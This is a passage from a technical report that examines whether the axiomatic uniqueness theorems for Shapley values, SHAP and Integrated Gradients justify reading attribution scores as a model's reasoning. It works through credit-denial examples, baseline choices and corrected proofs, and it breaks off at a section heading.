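# Do uniqueness theorems make attribution scores valid measurements of a model's reasoning?

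## Attribution scores and the argument from uniqueness

A neural network is a function that transforms input numbers into output numbers through a long, fixed sequence of arithmetic. A bank's credit model takes an applicant's record (late payments, length of credit history, share of available credit in use, recent credit inquiries) and returns an estimated risk of default. An image classifier takes the brightness of each pixel and returns a probability for each label. The arithmetic can involve billions of values set during training, so people can learn little about a particular answer by reading through it.

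Feature attribution summarises that arithmetic for a single answer. An attribution method takes a model and one input, and gives each part of the input an attribution score, which is a number for how much that part contributed to the output. A part can be a pixel, a column of a table, or a token (a word or a piece of one). The two methods with the best-known theory are Integrated Gradients and SHAP. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, and *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP. SHAP adapts the Shapley value, a rule from 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players.

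Both papers defend their scores with the same kind of theorem. Each lists a few properties that any sensible method should have, then proves that exactly one method, or one method within a family, has them all. This is a characterisation theorem, though most people in the field call it a "uniqueness theorem". Many users treat it as a reason to trust the scores as an account of how the model reached its answer. That inference has several steps, which are easy to conflate.

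### Dividing up a loan denial

Lenders in the United States have to tell a rejected applicant the principal reasons for the rejection, and researchers have proposed using attribution scores to find them. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives a small example of this use. Suppose a model expresses risk in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of default, and a rejected applicant has four problems that an approved applicant doesn't. A delinquency (a seriously late payment) adds 3 to the risk, and a run of recent inquiries adds 2.5. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4, though either one alone adds nothing. The total difference to explain is 9.5.

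The Shapley rule starts from the approved applicant's record, switches the four factors to the rejected applicant's values one at a time, and records how much the risk changes at each switch. It then averages each factor's changes over every possible order. Delinquency always adds 3 and inquiries always add 2.5. Of the two interacting factors, the one switched second adds the whole 4. Each is second in half the orders, so each gets 2.

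All four numbers compare the applicant with that one approved applicant, who serves as the baseline. A baseline is a reference input, or a distribution of reference inputs, against which the method counts contributions. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that one is needed because people who blame an outcome on a cause implicitly imagine the case without it, and for a network some input has to represent that absence. They suggest an all-black image for object recognition. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) uses an empty prompt for language models, and standard SHAP uses the model's average prediction over a population.

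Credit records have no obvious blank version, since a record full of zeros describes an unusual applicant. In the loan-denial method of *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), the lender therefore picks a reference point among acceptable applications, and that choice can determine the explanation. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) explained each simulated denial twice, once against a random sample of applicants who had just passed and once against the just-passing applicants whom the model treated as most similar to the rejected one. The leading reason changed for 32 percent of rejected applicants.

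One of those applicants, whom they picked as an extreme case, had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53 percent of the available revolving credit, such as credit cards. Against the random sample, delinquency scored 1.87 and revolving credit scored −0.07. Against the similar applicants, who all had delinquencies but used only 27 percent of their credit on average, delinquency fell to 0.61 and revolving credit rose to 1.14. The applicant's record and the model were the same in both comparisons. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that neither comparison group follows from the Shapley rule, so someone has to choose one.

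Choosing a baseline is part of choosing a value function, the rule that defines the model's output when only some features are present. In the loan example, missing features take the approved applicant's values, but other rules exist and give different scores.

### The axioms

Researchers call the properties in these theorems axioms. Five of them recur.

- Completeness: the scores add up to the output minus the baseline output, as 2, 2, 3 and 2.5 add up to 9.5. Game theorists call this efficiency.
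- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of their scores, so a bank that averages two models can average their attributions too. A weaker form goes by the name of additivity.
- Dummy: a feature that the function never depends on gets a score of zero.
- Symmetry: features that play interchangeable roles get equal scores, as short history and heavy credit use did above.
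- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same scores, however they compute it.

The lists of properties vary from paper to paper. Lundberg and Lee use three, which applied papers often quote. Local accuracy is the same property as completeness. Missingness requires that a feature absent from the input get a score of zero. Consistency requires that a feature's score not fall when the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to the output as before, whatever other features are present.

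Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they found the available experiments inadequate. One common test alters the highest-scoring pixels and checks whether the model's confidence drops. But the altered image may be unlike anything in the training data, and the confidence could drop for that reason alone. They report that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate artefacts of altering the data from faults in the model and faults in the attribution method. They used the axioms as a substitute for evidence that was hard to get, but later papers sometimes cite the axioms as if they were evidence.

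### The argument

Spelled out, the reasoning from theorem to trust goes like this:

1. A good measure of contribution must satisfy these axioms.
2. Only method M satisfies them.
3. So M's scores are the correct contributions.
4. So M's scores show how the model reasoned.

Almost no one states all four lines of the argument. Lundberg and Lee come close to stating the first three. They prove that only one method of a certain additive form has their three properties, and infer that methods of this form not based on Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency. They then offer SHAP values as a unified measure of feature importance. Sundararajan and colleagues are more guarded and call Integrated Gradients "somehow canonical" within its family. Sarpong and Commey (2026) reject the third line outright in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. They argue that the question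 of which of two conflicting attributions is correct is usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers.

The report tests line 2, a mathematical claim, in "What the uniqueness theorems prove" and "One theorem, many scores". It tests line 1 in "Are the axioms facts about networks or rules for sharing credit?". Line 3 is a claim about measurement, so the report tests it in the sections on measurement theory and on construct validity (roughly, whether a score measures what its name implies). It then checks line 4 against experiments, first on models in general and then on language models, before discussing what further evidence such a claim needs.

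### Who relies on it

Papers that introduce new methods make the argument from uniqueness most explicitly. In *TopoSHAP*, Papillon and Miolane (2026) explain networks that work on structures such as the rings in a molecule. They use the Shapley value because, they say, it is the only attribution that satisfies efficiency, symmetry, dummy and linearity. But they also compare their explanations with benchmark data, and they don't use the Shapley ranking to choose which parts of a network to keep, because Shapley values are unreliable for selection when two parts can do the same job.

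Naudot and colleagues likewise introduce the Shapley value as the only rule that satisfies a set of axioms, then set linearity aside because they never combine games. Although their calculations don't depend on linearity, the uniqueness claim does, because more than one rule satisfies the completeness, symmetry and dummy axioms.

*Multimodal Insights into Credit Risk Modelling* (2026) cites local accuracy, missingness and consistency as guarantees that make SHAP a "unique" tool for interpreting credit scoring models. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) lists rejection notices, fairness checks, and internal and external audits among the uses that depend on consistent SHAP explanations.

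Medical papers tend to cite the axioms but not the uniqueness result. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, a review, describes SHAP as the dominant explanation method in its field and credits the axioms with making it principled rather than heuristic, but warns that it can split credit arbitrarily among closely correlated measurements. Li (2026), in *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis*, goes further and argues that the guarantees make SHAP particularly suitable for high-stakes medical decisions. As evidence, Li reports that SHAP and a rival method, LIME, gave the same top three features. This was an easy test for both methods because the model was a logistic regression, whose coefficients anyone can read directly.

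Line 4 appears almost word for word in a cardiology study. In *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral*, Chunta, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) trained a model on patients in Calgary to predict who would go on to an invasive examination of the heart's arteries after a CT scan. They cite SHAP's three properties, then apply SHAP to patients at other hospitals to see whether the model's "reasoning" had transferred. Because they had frozen the model before testing it elsewhere, its computation was the same at every hospital. The features that moved its predictions most could still differ between groups of patients. It is reasonable to check for that difference, but "reasoning" is an odd word for what is being compared.

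### What "how the model reasoned" could mean

"Reasoning" can mean several things. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), separates what a model predicts from how it gets there. It defines the "how" as the way a system comes to its prediction, the cues it uses and how it reasons about the prediction. Any of these can differ without the others differing, and an attribution score may be good evidence about one and no evidence about another.

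On the most modest reading, attribution scores indicate which inputs the output depends on. In the textbook's example, a car classifier might use the body of the car or the highway behind it. Attribution scores can be good evidence of this kind of dependence. If a method satisfies the dummy axiom, a nonzero score shows that the function uses that feature somewhere. A score near zero doesn't show that the function ignores the feature. Sudjianto and Burakov's applicant got −0.07 for revolving credit from a model that often relies on it, when the comparison applicants were on average using just as much of their credit.

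A rejected borrower probably cares more about response, meaning how the output would change if the inputs did. Shanklin and colleagues designed their four-factor example to show the difference. A notice with room for two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries, which have the highest Shapley scores, at 3 and 2.5. But correcting the credit-use figure alone would cut the risk by 4, because the joint penalty disappears when either of its two factors does. If that figure was a clerical error, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

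Changing one factor at a time can also miss factors that matter. If two factors are bad and either is enough to trigger a penalty, fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so a one-at-a-time test finds no effect from either. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) gives a related example from real loan data. Two applications had the same most important features by attribution, but they shared only one of the sets of changes that would have reversed each decision.

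Changing an input may also affect the model's output without having the same effect in the world. Lowering a person's credit use in the input lowers the model's estimate, but whether using less credit would make the person more likely to repay is a separate, causal question. Sarpong and Commey note that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference, and that papers rarely state the assumptions needed to interpret those associations as causal.

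Engineers who talk about a model's reasoning often mean its internal computation, the intermediate steps that produced the output. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains that the implementation invariance axiom requires attributions to be independent of how a model implements its function. If two credit models have identical outputs, but one looks up a stored table while the other calculates the joint penalty step by step, any method that obeys the axiom must give them identical scores. The scores alone therefore can't be evidence for one process over the other. Sundararajan and colleagues count this as a virtue because training can settle on different internal values for the same function, and they don't want attributions to depend on which values it happens to reach. The axiom suits their stated aim of understanding input-output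 behaviour, but it is hard to reconcile with line 4 if "reasoned" refers to the internal steps.

Language models add a fourth candidate, the reasoning they write down. Many of them produce a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps in ordinary language, before the answer. Mucsányi and colleagues (2023) describe worked examples in a prompt as teaching a model to rely on the right cues and also to explain itself. The second claim can be false even if the first is true, because the written steps are also output and may not match whatever produced the answer. In their experiments, Naudot and colleagues compute scores that measure how closely a model's response resembles its response to the full prompt as parts of that prompt are included or removed. A high score for one part means that, on average, the response is less like the full-prompt response without it. The model's written explanation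 could still omit that part or credit something else.

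## What the uniqueness theorems prove

Line 2 of the argument from uniqueness is the claim that only one method satisfies the chosen axioms. A proof can settle such a claim, and Shapley proved it for his own rule in 1953. The matching claims for SHAP and Integrated Gradients were false as first published. Later authors corrected them by adding conditions, and anyone who relies on the theorems has to accept those conditions too.

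### Shapley's theorem of 1953

Lloyd Shapley studied games in which players can team up. A game with n players is a table v that lists, for every group S of players, the amount v(S) that the group can win by itself. Game theorists call each group a coalition, and the empty coalition wins 0. They call a rule that takes any such table and returns one number per player a "value". When the theory is applied to a model, the players are the features, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present, minus the baseline output. The theorem takes the table as given, so someone must already have chosen the value function v.

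As the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry gives it, Shapley's rule is:

φᵢ(v) = Σ (s − 1)! (n − s)! / n! × (v(S) − v(S without i))

The sum runs over all coalitions S that contain player i, and s is the number of players in S. The last factor is i's marginal contribution to S, the amount that S loses if i leaves. If players join one at a time, there are n! possible orders, and in (s − 1)! (n − s)! of them the players who arrive before i are exactly the other members of S. The fraction is the share of orders in which this happens. So the sum is the same average over orders as in the loan-denial example.

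The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies completeness, dummy, symmetry and additivity. (Shapley combined completeness and dummy into a single equivalent axiom.) The proof takes four steps.

It begins with very simple games. Each has a coalition R and an amount c, and assigns c to any coalition that includes all of R and zero to any other. Game theorists call this a unanimity game because a coalition missing even one member of R gets nothing.

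Three of the axioms determine the scores in such a game. Players outside R never change the payoff, so they get zero by the dummy axiom. The members of R are interchangeable, so they get equal scores by symmetry. The scores add up to c by completeness, so each of the r members of R gets c/r.

The third step is to show that every game is a sum of unanimity games in exactly one way. The amount for a single player is what that player wins alone. The amount for a pair is what the pair wins beyond its members' separate amounts. In general, the amount for a coalition is its entry in the table minus the amounts for all the smaller coalitions inside it. If we work up from single players to the full group, each entry determines exactly one amount, and together the amounts reproduce the whole table.

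Finally, by additivity, a player's score in a sum of games is the sum of that player's scores in each game. Player i's score must therefore be the total of c/r over all the unanimity games whose coalition includes i. Any rule that obeys the axioms must give that number, so at most one rule can obey them. The average over orders does, which is easy to check. For instance, the players' contributions in each order add up to what the full group wins, so their averages do too.

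The loan denial's table is a sum of three unanimity games: 3 for delinquency alone, 2.5 for inquiries alone, and 4 for short history and heavy credit use together. We can therefore get the scores 3, 2.5, 2 and 2 without listing any of the 24 orders.

### Which games, and which axioms

*On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* recounts that Shapley stated his theorem for superadditive games, in which two separate coalitions never lose by merging. Credit models can easily break that condition, because two problems may overlap and add less risk together than they do separately. The proof above doesn't use superadditivity, so the theorem holds for every table. Shapley also asked what happens if the theory covers only simple games, where each coalition either wins or loses. Adding two simple games usually produces a table that isn't a simple game, so additivity rarely applies. The same paper provides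 separate axioms for simple games.

Additivity can also look odd because it constrains one model's scores through other models that nobody has built. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that the argument needs far fewer games than Shapley used. The axioms determine the scores for a game v even if they are applied only to games built by adding and subtracting v's own subgames, which are the tables that result when some players are always absent. With two players, for example, subtracting from v the game in which only player 1 can take part and the game in which only player 2 can leaves a multiple of the unanimity game for the pair.

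Uniqueness depends on each axiom. For example, without symmetry, a rule could add the features in one fixed order and credit each with the change it makes to the model's output. Each order gives a different rule, and all of these rules satisfy completeness, dummy and additivity.

Without additivity there are also many rules, and some have their own uniqueness theorems. *ESENSC* (Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that uses only what each feature adds when it arrives first and when it arrives last. The rule averages these two numbers, then spreads any shortfall or excess equally over the features for which at least one of the two isn't zero. For n features, it needs at most 2n + 2 entries of the table, while the exact Shapley value needs all 2ⁿ.

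Suppose three features add 1 to the output only when all three are present, and a fourth adds 1 by itself. The Shapley scores are 1/3 for each of the three and 1 for the fourth. ESENSC gives 0.375 to each of the three and 0.875 to the fourth. These scores also add up to 2 and treat the three joint features alike, but they break additivity, because ESENSC matches Shapley on each part of the model taken separately but not on the whole. Hiraki and colleagues prove that, for any number of features except three, ESENSC is the only rule that satisfies completeness, dummy and three further axioms, one of which limits how much of the table the rule may use. So being the only method that satisfies a list of axioms means little until one has examined the axioms.

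### Monotonicity in place of additivity

*Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (H. P. Young, 1982 working paper, published as an article in 1985) replaces additivity and dummy with strong monotonicity, which Lundberg and Lee later renamed consistency. Strong monotonicity requires that if a player's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in one game as in another, the player's score is too. The Shapley value is still the only rule that satisfies completeness, symmetry and this new axiom.

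In the first step of the proof, if a player's marginal contributions are the same in two games, monotonicity applies in both directions, so the player's scores must be equal. A player's score can therefore depend only on that player's own marginal contributions. In a game where every group of players wins nothing, symmetry and completeness give everyone a score of zero. A player who contributes nothing in some other game has the same marginal contributions as in this one, so that player also scores zero. The dummy property therefore follows from the other axioms and doesn't need to be assumed.

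The rest of the proof is by induction. Young writes any game as a fully symmetric game minus multiples of unanimity games, and inducts on the number of unanimity terms. If there are none, all players are interchangeable and share the total equally. Otherwise, if a player is outside the coalition of at least one unanimity game, deleting that term leaves the player's contributions unchanged. The player's score is therefore the same as in a game with one fewer term, where the induction has already settled the scores. Any remaining players belong to every coalition, so they are interchangeable and split the rest of the total equally.

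Young remarks that the proof needs only the condition that a player's score depends on that player's own contributions, which he thinks is barely stronger than the dummy axiom. Additivity then follows. His theorem is useful to someone who accepts monotonicity but sees no reason to accept additivity, although it relies heavily on symmetry.

### How Young's theorem became the SHAP theorem

Lundberg and Lee took their uniqueness result from Young. They describe an input by a row of on/off switches, one per feature or group of features, together with a mapping that turns any setting of the switches into something the model can process. An explanation is then a linear function of the switches:

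g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φₘz′ₘ

Here z′ᵢ is 1 if switch i is on and 0 if it is off, and φᵢ is its score. Six existing methods, including LIME, fit this form. Local accuracy and consistency come from Young's theorem, and missingness requires a score of zero for any switch that is already off in the input being explained. Young also needed symmetry, but Lundberg and Lee argue that in their setting it follows from consistency, so they leave it out. They prove that, for a given mapping, only the Shapley values satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency.

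van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, shows that symmetry doesn't follow. The counterexample is a fixed-order rule like the one above, except that it removes features instead of adding them. Suppose a model outputs 3 with both features on, 1 with either one on, and 0 with neither. Removing feature 1 lowers the output by 2, and then removing feature 2 lowers it by 1, so the scores are 2 and 1. The features are interchangeable and the Shapley value gives them 1.5 each. But the fixed-order scores add up correctly, which is local accuracy. They also satisfy consistency, because each score is a single marginal contribution, and it can't fall if all the feature's contributions rise or stay the same.

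van Batenburg found two more faults. The weights in the printed formula are wrong. In an example with three switches, one of them off in the input, the scores add up to 1 although the output rises by 2. And if symmetry applies to every switch, as Lundberg and Lee's wording suggests, then no method at all can satisfy it together with local accuracy and missingness. A switch that is off must score zero, and it can drag an interchangeable switch that is on down to zero with it.

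The thesis restricts symmetry and consistency to the switches that are on, corrects the weights, and proves the theorem in full by converting models into games and applying Young's result. The Shapley value has always satisfied symmetry, so this changes the list of guarantees but not the rule. The list needed to change because a rule that always removes features in the same order also has the three properties that *Multimodal Insights into Credit Risk Modelling* cites as making SHAP unique.

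### Integrated Gradients and other path methods

Shapley's table holds the model's output only for inputs where every feature has either its baseline value or its actual value. A neural network also has outputs for the values in between. Integrated Gradients uses the network's gradients at these values, which are the rates at which the output changes as each feature changes slightly.

Imagine moving from the baseline x′ to the input x in tiny steps. At each step the output changes by a small amount, and that amount is (nearly) a sum with one term per feature: the gradient for the feature times the distance the feature just moved. Credit each feature with its own terms and add them up over the whole journey. Any route from x′ to x gives an attribution method in this way, and Sundararajan and colleagues call these path methods. Integrated Gradients takes the straight line:

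IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

F is the function the network computes, ∂F/∂xᵢ is its gradient for feature i, and t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, programs approximate the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line.

For well-behaved functions, every path method satisfies four of the axioms. Completeness holds because the small changes along a path add up to the total change. Dummy holds because a feature the function doesn't depend on has a gradient of zero everywhere. Linearity holds because gradients and integrals are both linear. Implementation invariance holds because gradients depend only on the function, not on how a network computes it. An average over several paths has the same four properties. The Shapley value with a fixed baseline is an average over n! paths, each of which moves one feature at a time all the way from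 its baseline value to its actual value.

Sundararajan and colleagues argue for Integrated Gradients by claiming that path methods are the only methods that satisfy the four axioms, and that the straight line is the only path that also preserves symmetry. They concede that the Shapley value also satisfies all the axioms if one allows averages over paths. In their example, the function returns the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives the whole output of 1 to the first feature, and the Shapley value gives each feature 1/2. They say that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective".

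### Why the uniqueness claim was false

For the first step, they cite a 2004 cost-sharing theorem by the economist Eric Friedman instead of giving their own proof. In his problem, several participants each demand some quantity of a service, F gives the total cost of meeting the demands, and a rule divides that cost among the participants. Friedman proved that the rules that satisfy completeness, additivity and dummy are exactly the averages of monotone path methods. Along a monotone path, each feature moves in only one direction.

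Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) checked whether Friedman's cost-sharing theorem carries over to neural networks in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron*. Friedman assumes that meeting no demand costs nothing, that the cost function is smooth, that the cost never falls when someone demands more, and that nobody's share is negative. These assumptions are sensible for sharing costs, but a network's output can fall when a feature rises, and attribution scores are often negative, such as the −0.07 for revolving credit in Sudjianto and Burakov's example.

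This difference makes the claim false. Suppose F = x₁ × x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0). The output is 0 at both points. Consider the path that goes from (0, 0) to (0, 1), then to (1, 1), and then to (1, 0). On the first stretch x₁ is 0, so the output stays at 0 and neither feature gets credit. On the second, x₁ rises while x₂ is 1, so feature 1 gets a score of 1. On the third, x₂ falls while x₁ is 1, so feature 2 gets −1. The scores add up to 0, as completeness requires. The method also satisfies linearity, dummy and implementation invariance, because every path method does. But on the unit square F never falls when a feature rises, so no monotone path from the baseline to the input, or average of such paths, can give a negative score. This method therefore satisfies all four axioms without being an average of monotone path methods, which the claim says is impossible.

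In the counterexample, feature 2 gets a score of −1 even though it has the same value in the input as in the baseline. This seems absurd, but it doesn't violate any of the four axioms. Friedman's setting excluded such scores by requiring cost shares to be non-negative, but the version of the theorem for networks omits this requirement. It was explicit in the early theory. Integrated Gradients goes back to a cost-sharing rule derived from the work of Robert Aumann and Shapley, and *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I* (Aumann and Shapley, 1968) lists positivity as an axiom, along with symmetry and linearity.

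The claim might hold if "path methods" included paths that double back. Lundstrom and colleagues consider this broader definition but leave open whether every method that satisfies the four axioms would then be an average of path methods. Friedman's theorem doesn't settle the question because it covers only monotone paths.

They found the same gap in two later papers that applied cost-sharing theorems. One of these, from 2020, claimed that any method with linearity and affine scale invariance can be written as a difference between two cost-sharing solutions. Affine scale invariance means that changing a feature's units, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and adjusting the model to match leaves the scores unchanged. The counterexample, a method for functions of one feature, returns the baseline output minus the output. It satisfies both axioms but gives every score the wrong sign.

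### The trouble with symmetry and with kinks

Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, had already found a fault in the second step, where symmetry is supposed to single out the straight line. The symmetry axiom applies only when two interchangeable features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. The path must then keep the two features equal throughout. In all other cases the axiom doesn't constrain the path, so it can bend. Lerma and Lucas construct a path for two features that is straight when the features' values match at both ends and generally curved otherwise, with a bend that depends on how far apart the values are. This path preserves symmetry but differs from the one Integrated Gradients uses. They admit that the example is artificial and still recommend the straight line as the simplest path that works.

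Lerma and Lucas also found a gap in the proof of completeness. The original paper assumes that the network's function is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere, which isn't sufficient. Cantor's staircase, for example, rises continuously from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere, so adding up its slopes gives 0 instead of the actual change of 1. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness under a stronger assumption that common networks meet, that there is a limit to how steep the function can get. But their proof also requires the gradient to exist at almost every point of the path, and this can fail for very simple functions. One example is the function that returns the larger of x₁ and x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The straight path between these points follows the line x₁ = x₂, where the gradient doesn't exist, so Integrated Gradients can't produce any scores.

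### The repaired theorems

Lundstrom and colleagues restore the first step by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no feature may get a negative score if the output never falls as any feature moves from its baseline value towards its actual value. The axiom adapts Friedman's ban on negative shares to functions that can both rise and fall.

With the new axiom, the theorem holds for smooth functions. A method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity exactly when it is an average of monotone path methods. The proof mainly relies on the fact that a smooth function on a box has a maximum steepness, so adding a steep enough linear function produces a sum that never decreases. Friedman's theorem applies to that sum. By linearity, subtracting the linear function's scores then leaves the scores of the original function. The result extends to networks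 with creases, provided that the method gives scores for these networks and almost all of the paths it uses cross the creases rather than run along them.

That theorem leaves a very large family of methods, including both Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value with a fixed baseline. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) later published in a journal version, gives four ways to single out Integrated Gradients:

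- Among methods that use one monotone path, it is the only one with symmetry and affine scale invariance. Scale invariance forces the path to keep the same shape for every input and baseline, so Lerma and Lucas's bends are no longer possible.
- Among all methods that use a baseline, it is the only one with linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity and proportionality. Proportionality says that if the output depends only on the sum of the features, then with a baseline of zero the scores are proportional to the features' values.
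- It is also the only one with completeness, linearity, dummy and symmetric monotonicity, at least for smooth functions. (Networks with creases need a slightly stronger list.) Symmetric monotonicity extends Young's idea to comparisons between features. If the output is never less steep in one feature than in another, the first must get at least as high a score per unit of change, and the same goes for comparisons across two functions.
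- The last characterisation starts from products of powers, such as x₁ times x₂ squared, and fixes by decree how to split each one. A continuity condition extends the split to other smooth functions.

Each list must exclude the Shapley value. The first excludes it by definition, because the Shapley value averages many paths. The second excludes it through proportionality. For example, the function (x₁ + x₂)³ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 2) has an output of 27. Integrated Gradients attributes 9 and 18 to the two inputs, in proportion to their values, while the Shapley value attributes 10 and 17. The paper acknowledges that proportionality seems more sensible for dividing the return on pooled investments than for explaining a model, and says that whether it fits depends on the application. It also concludes that "it is unlikely that there is a single best attribution method".

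### One function, two sets of scores

The two rules disagree even on a function as simple as f = x₁ × x₂², with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0). The output rises from 0 to 1, so each rule divides a total of 1 between x₁ and x₂.

For the Shapley value, the table is filled in by setting missing features to their baseline value of 0. The output is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise, because a missing feature makes the product 0. This is a unanimity game for the pair, so each feature scores 1/2.

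Integrated Gradients integrates each feature's gradient along the straight line, where both features equal t at point t. The gradient for x₁ is x₂², which is t² on the line, so the score for x₁ is the integral of t² from 0 to 1, which is 1/3. The gradient for x₂ is 2 × x₁ × x₂, which is 2t² on the line, so the score for x₂ is 2/3.

| | Shapley value | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Score of x₁ | 1/2 | 1/3 |
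| Score of x₂ | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| What the rule uses | outputs at the four corners | gradients along the diagonal |
| How it splits a product of powers | equally among the features in it | in proportion to the powers |

Both rules satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and symmetry, and each is the only rule of its kind by its own theorem. The theorems don't contradict each other, because they cover different things and define symmetry differently. Shapley's theorem covers rules that take a table of corner values. x₁ and x₂ are interchangeable in that table, so symmetry requires equal scores. The symmetry axiom for Integrated Gradients requires equal scores only when the function itself is symmetric. Here it isn't, since f(0.5, 1) is 0.5 and f(1, 0.5) is 0.25, so scores of 1/3 and 2/3 don't violate the axiom.

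The same goes for the dummy axiom. For g = x₁ × x₂ × (1 − x₂), with the same input and baseline, the output is 0 at all four corners. Neither feature changes any value in Shapley's table, so both score 0. Between the corners, g depends on both features, and Integrated Gradients gives them 1/6 and −1/6.

The gap grows with larger powers. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, with both inputs 2 and both baselines 0, the Shapley value still splits the output equally, while Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a hundred times as much as x₂. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* calls the equal split naive and the Integrated Gradients split equitable, because evaluating the product multiplies by x₁ a hundred times. One could reply that setting either feature to 0 makes the whole output 0, so neither deserves more credit than the other. The theorems can't settle this disagreement, since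 each takes one side's axioms as given.

### A conditional statement about rules

Correctly stated, each of these theorems proves that if a rule assigns scores to every function or game in a class and satisfies the listed axioms throughout that class, then the rule is M.

The theorem is about whole rules and does little to constrain any single set of scores. Suppose someone proposes 0.9 and 0.1 as the scores for x₁ × x₂² above. They add up to 1. The function has no dummy feature and no interchangeable pair, so the dummy and symmetry axioms don't apply, and linearity only links its scores to those for other functions. To reject these scores using the theorem, one has to know the rule that produced them and show that it breaks an axiom somewhere, possibly on a function that nobody would ever use as a model. The same holds for Lundberg and Lee's inference about methods not based on Shapley values.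 Once symmetry is back on the list, such a method must break one of the axioms somewhere, but its scores for a particular loan applicant aren't necessarily worse.

The theorems also apply to exact scores, which are often impractical to compute. With thirty features, Shapley's table has more than a billion entries. Lundberg and Lee therefore propose estimating the scores from a sample of the entries, and some of their shortcuts assume that the features are independent or that the model is linear. An estimate has the guaranteed properties only to the extent that it is close to the exact score.

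Line 2 of the argument is therefore true once it includes all the axioms and the class of functions or games on which they hold.

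## One theorem, many scores: the choices made before the axioms apply

Shapley's theorem assumes a table with a value for every subset of features, but a network only gives outputs for complete inputs. A credit model with ten features needs all ten numbers to return anything, so it has no output for "late payments only". Its table has 1,024 entries, and the output for the actual applicant fills one of them. Someone has to decide what an absent feature means before the other 1,023 can be filled.

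The value function must be chosen before the axioms apply, and the uniqueness proofs leave that choice open. For instance, van Batenburg's corrected SHAP theorem holds for any given way of switching features off. Methods that don't use Shapley values can have the same problem. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes 26 explanation methods as combinations of three choices, the first of which is how to remove a feature.

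### Four meanings of "absent"

Let x be the input to explain, S the set of features that count as present, and x_S the values of x on those features. Four rules cover most of the literature. (The formulas omit the constant that makes the empty group worth 0, which doesn't affect the scores.)

- Single baseline: v(S) = f(x_S, b_rest). Absent features take their values from one reference input b.
- Average over baselines, also known as the marginal expectation: v(S) = E[f(x_S, B_rest)]. Here B is a random member of a reference population. The program takes that person's record, overwrites the features in S with the applicant's values, runs the model, and averages over many people.
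- Conditional expectation: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. This is the average output for people who really do share the applicant's values on S.
- Causal intervention: v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]. The "do" is Judea Pearl's notation for setting a variable from outside instead of observing it. Whatever the features in S cause changes along with them, but their own causes stay as they were.

Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, illustrate the difference with a salary model whose features are age, education and seniority. When only education is present, the marginal rule fills in the age and seniority of random employees, even if those values are implausible for someone with that education. The conditional rule draws from employees with the same education, so the typical age shifts too, even though education doesn't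 affect age. The causal rule shifts seniority, which education affects, and leaves age unchanged. Applying it requires knowing which features cause which.

Many papers confusingly call the marginal rule "interventional", following an argument by Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019). *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* distinguishes a person's real features from the numbers typed into the program. Typing in a different education level leaves the other numbers unchanged, so an intervention on the program's inputs reduces to the marginal rule.

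SHAP itself uses two of the definitions. Lundberg and Lee define its scores with the conditional expectation, but KernelSHAP, their general-purpose estimator, fills in absent features with the marginal rule, as Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020). Researchers still disagree about which version is standard. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) calls the marginal version dominant and notes that the most common software uses it. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), from the same month, calls the conditional version standard.

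### A score for a feature the model never uses

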